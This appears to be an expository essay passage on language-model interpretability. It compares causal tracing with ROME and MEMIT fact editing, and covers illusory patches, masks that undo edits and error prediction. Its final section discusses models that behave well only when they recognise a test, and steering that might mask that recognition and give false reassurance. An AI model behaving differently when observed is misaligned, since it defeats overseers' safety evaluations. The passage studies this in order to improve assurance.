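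Meng and colleagues chose which layer to edit from tracing results averaged over many facts. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested whether tracing a particular fact shows where to edit it. They used 652 facts that GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, completed correctly. Researchers usually edit layers 4 to 9 of this model, but tracing located many of the facts in earlier or later layers.

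The rewrite score measures how well an edit succeeds. If an edit raises the probability of the new answer from p to p′, the score is (p′ − p)/(1 − p), so a score of 1 means that the model gives the new answer a probability of 1. ROME averaged 99 per cent at layer 6 and more than 96 per cent at every other layer tested except the last. At layer 6, facts with stronger tracing effects were slightly harder to rewrite (a correlation of −0.13), and in most layers the two were almost unrelated. The choice of layer explained 94.7 per cent of the variance in rewrite scores. Adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8 per cent.

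The last comparison is weaker evidence against tracing than it seems, because scores this high leave tracing little to explain. But Hase and colleagues also tried three other editing methods and four other goals, including erasing a fact and strengthening it. In these experiments, the choice of layer explained 58.5 per cent of the variance on average, and tracing never added more than 3.2 points, even when the goal was to erase a fact.

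They conclude that tracing shows which states carry information about a fact, while editing shows where changing the weights can alter the answer. They still consider tracing useful because it drew attention to the last token of the subject's name, where ROME works better than at other tokens.

### How an edit resembles a patch

Makelov and colleagues offer a mechanism for these results. They showed that a ROME edit does nearly the same thing as an intervention along one direction of the hidden state, and that this intervention depends on the nullspace of W_out, just as the illusory patches they had found for the same kind of facts did.

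Consider an intervention that replaces a hidden state x with x − (v·x)v, where v can have any length. It changes the block's output by −(v·x)W_out v. To imitate the edit, this has to be close to (b·x)a for ordinary states, which means that W_out v must point along a and −(v·x) must rise and fall with b·x. Makelov and colleagues look for a v of the form

v = αW⁺a + u,

where α is a number, W⁺ is the pseudoinverse of W_out, and u lies in the nullspace. The first part determines what the intervention writes, because W_out turns W⁺a into a. The second part doesn't affect what is written, which leaves it free to make v·x depend on the subject in the right way.

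In layers 20 to 35 of GPT-2 XL, the best such intervention closely matched ROME in rewrite scores, the direction it read from the state, and how much it disturbed the model overall. When the researchers removed u, every rewrite score fell below 0.001. The intervention had identified the subject almost entirely from activity that has no effect on W_out's output.

The match isn't perfect, and it requires letting v have any length, which an ordinary patch doesn't allow. Conversely, for every one-direction patch that changes a fact, there is a rank-one edit with the same effect at the patched token. Applying these edits permanently, so that they acted on every token, made almost no difference to the models' predictions.

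This explains why ROME can work in a layer that doesn't store the fact, because by their earlier argument most middle layers should contain the directions ROME needs.

A weight edit can make a previously disconnected direction a working part of the network. For example, the two-neuron component of the toy network has hidden state (x, 0) and output weights (0, 2), so its output is always 0. Changing the weights to (1, 2) makes the output x, and the first neuron then affects the output in every run without any patching. Makelov and colleagues note that fact editing is by definition allowed to alter the model. A successful edit therefore doesn't show that the original network stored the fact in the edited layer.

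### What an edit leaves behind

If the original fact is stored elsewhere in the model, an edit may only override it without erasing it. Holmov, Youssef and colleagues (2026), in *One Mask to Rule Them All*, tested this by trying to undo edits without knowing which facts the edits had changed. They trained a single mask to make thousands of differently edited models rank their original answers above the edited ones again. The mask sets a fixed selection of the edited layer's weights to zero.

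In GPT-2 XL, a mask covering 10 per cent of the layer's weights reversed 82 per cent of ROME edits it had not been trained on, and 77 per cent of the time the model's top prediction was the same as before the edit. Masks for other models reversed 79 per cent of new ROME edits in Llama-3.2 and 68 per cent in Qwen-2.5. Although the researchers trained the mask for its effect on the answer, as with DAS, a fixed mask could hardly have supplied the right answers itself for some 1,700 new subjects, so the rest of the model must still have held them.

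The edits seem to work largely through attention. The edited layer writes an unusually strong signal, and later attention layers give it too much weight, which suppresses the original fact. The mask removes this excess. Keeping it in place during editing reduced ROME's success rate from 98 to 38 per cent. Tanyel and Ayvaz found that learned patches often work by redirecting attention too. Holmov and colleagues think suppression also explains why edits rarely carry over to related facts. A model edited to name Lyon as the capital of France should also change many related answers, but it usually doesn't.

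Editing has other problems that have less to do with hidden pathways. In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) used six methods to correct wrong answers given by Llama-2-7b-chat. The edited models answered 38.5 per cent of the questions correctly on average, compared with about 96 per cent under the usual tests. A slightly corrected version of ROME scored 58.5 per cent. The usual tests hide many errors because they feed the model the correct words of the answer as it generates each next word, and stop it at the right length. After 1,000 successive edits, the average success rate was about 10 per cent.

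*ROME* edits can also damage the rest of the model. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) reports that a single edit placing China in Antarctica caused a 50-fold increase in perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. This can happen because the formula divides the vector a by b·k, so an abnormally small b·k makes the edit enormous. In this case, both b·k and the size of the edit were outside their normal ranges by a factor of about a thousand.

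Later methods avoid some of these problems. *On Scope Classification and Current Knowledge-Editing Benchmarks* (2026) reports that after 25 successive edits, ROME had lost its earlier edits and spoiled unrelated answers. MEMIT, a related method that spreads each edit over several layers, had neither problem in the same kind of test on GPT-J. Yet Holmov and colleagues could reverse 70 to 78 per cent of new MEMIT edits with a mask, so an edit can leave the old fact in place even when it does little damage to the rest of the model.

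### Finding where a model computes something

Where a model stores an old fact may not matter to someone who only wants a different answer, but it matters a great deal to someone who wants to remove the fact, for example because it is dangerous. A model that has stopped giving the answer may still contain the fact, and anyone with access to the weights may be able to recover it.

Many studies test a claim about location by intervening at the identified place and checking that the behaviour changes. Hase and colleagues point out that this doesn't show whether intervening elsewhere would have produced the same change. If ROME works in nearly every layer, its success in layer 6 is poor evidence that layer 6 is special. The same applies to learned patches, since DAS found a usable direction even in an MLP block with random weights. An intervention supports a claim about location only if it fails,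 or works much less well, in places that the claim excludes.

### Predicting behaviour on unfamiliar inputs

Prediction is a better test of whether a located structure is real, because the model has to produce the behaviour on its own. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* would also place the value of an explanation in prediction. Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, tried to predict when Llama-3-8B-Instruct would give a wrong answer. Across five tasks, they altered the inputs in ten ways that kept the task the same but made the model less accurate, such as translating the names in IOI sentences.

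Their main method, counterfactual simulation, uses a subspace that DAS found in the residual stream on familiar inputs. The researchers copy its contents from a new input into several familiar ones that the model handles correctly. If the outputs change as they should, the model has probably computed the variable properly on the new input, and the method predicts a correct answer. They compared the method with the model's own confidence and with linear probes trained to distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

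The score is the probability that a method ranks a randomly chosen correct answer above a randomly chosen wrong one, so guessing gives 0.5. These are the results for one alteration of each task, with the best of four versions of the confidence measure:

| Altered input | Counterfactual simulation | Probe on located variable | Probe on last token | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI, names in another language | 0.997 | 0.806 | 0.607 | 0.767 |
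| Is a price within a range, other currency format | 0.856 | 0.693 | 0.627 | 0.631 |
| Recalling facts, other examples in the prompt | 0.931 | 0.917 | 0.858 | 0.739 |
| Multiple-choice questions, distracting text added | 0.810 | 0.694 | 0.694 | 0.770 |
| Following an instruction, reworded | 0.772 | 0.650 | 0.648 | 0.739 |

Counterfactual simulation did best on eight of the ten alterations and improved the average score by 13.84 per cent over earlier methods. Its success depends partly on implementation details. In the price task, a version that compared the first words of the output instead of extracting the answer scored only 0.624.

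The two probe columns are the cleanest comparison because they differ only in the choice of features. Features from the located variable predicted errors better in the first three tasks but made almost no difference in the last two. Huang and colleagues had only a partial account of the mechanism for those two tasks, and for multiple-choice questions that account covered little more than the format. Located structure seems to help most where researchers already understand the task well.

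Subspaces with higher IIA generally predicted errors better, but this pattern did not hold once IIA was close to 1. Some subspaces in early layers had a strong effect when patched but predicted errors poorly, probably because the model computes those variables correctly whether or not it gets the answer right. Huang and colleagues therefore suggest choosing between subspaces with similar IIAs by how well they predict errors.

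This is good evidence that causal analysis can find something useful, but it doesn't directly test for illusions, because the study compared located features with other features and didn't compare faithful subspaces with illusory ones. A direction that carries information the model never uses might also do well. If it holds the right value when the model's answer is wrong, patching it would produce a different answer, and counterfactual simulation would correctly predict an error. A more direct test would be whether the residual stream direction for IOI predicts the model's mistakes better than the MLP direction that Makelov and colleagues reject.

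### The pragmatic case

Neel Nanda, who supervised the 2023 paper on the illusion, now leads a team at Google DeepMind that has given up the goal of completely reverse-engineering networks. DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published in late 2025, proposes choosing problems that matter for the safety of advanced AI and measuring progress on proxy tasks that stand in for the real goal. It recommends starting with the simplest methods, such as prompting, steering, probing and reading the model's written reasoning, and developing new ones only when these fail. Wiblin, who interviewed Nanda, reports that Nanda no longer sees a path to a deep and reliable understanding of what AI systems are thinking.

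The history of fact editing supports this view. Meng and colleagues had a theory about where facts are stored, and their editing method worked even where tracing contradicted the theory. Testing edits at different layers was a better way to choose where to edit than tracing. Researchers still don't agree on what counts as a true explanation, so waiting for agreement before using these tools could take a long time.

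Pragmatists can also answer the worry about illusions by measuring whether an intervention works on new cases, which doesn't require deciding what counts as a variable. Yang and colleagues exposed the inflated scores of editing methods by asking the edited models ordinary questions, without examining pathways. If a hidden pathway makes an intervention fragile, a sufficiently realistic test should show it. Preferring simple methods also reduces the danger in advance, because computing a direction as the difference of two averages leaves far less room to exploit such pathways than training a direction for its effect.

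This argument is convincing when a test resembles the intended use, but less so when the hypotheses that matter predict the same test results. *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* defends the older goal of mechanistic understanding for this reason, arguing that it helps most when outside evidence can't tell the hypotheses apart. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* adds that if interpretability has to beat methods that ignore a model's internals, the work that survives will be whatever improves the score, whether or not it improves understanding.

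### Assuring others that a model is safe

Ordinary safety tests can't distinguish a model that behaves well in general from one that behaves well because it recognises that it is being tested. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) draws on Anthropic's work on this problem in Claude Sonnet, where simple steering, which adds a vector to the model's activations, was more effective than complex methods. Nanda presents this work as an example for pragmatic research to follow, and it addresses a real safety problem with an existing tool.

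Suppose a developer steers a model so that it no longer seems to notice it is being tested, finds that it behaves as well as before, and cites this as evidence that it will behave well in use. This inference holds only if the steering changed the same recognition of tests that ordinarily guides the model's behaviour. If the steering instead works through a separate route that only stops the model from mentioning tests, the model may still recognise them. A model that behaves well only when tested would then produce the same result, so the developer would be wrong to take it as reassurance.

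Steering can also raise a false alarm about ordinary use. If the steered model behaves badly, the vector may have pushed it into a state that no real input would produce, though the behavior would still be a reason to investigate. For a safety claim, false reassurance is the more serious error, and a higher steering success rate wouldn't rule it out.

Without steering, the model's states should differ along the vector between obvious tests and realistic use, and steering with a random vector of the same length shouldn't have the same effect. The best check is to make the tests themselves more realistic, without steering. If the model's behaviour changes in the same way as it does under steering, the vector probably acts on something the model really uses.

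Fact editing raises the same issue in a simpler form. Tests can support the claim that an edited model no longer gives a particular answer, but Holmov and colleagues' mask, which reverses edits, shows that the model can still contain the original fact. Such a mask could also help undo malicious changes to a published model or make new ones harder. They found it by studying how edits work, after the usual tests had counted those edits as successes.
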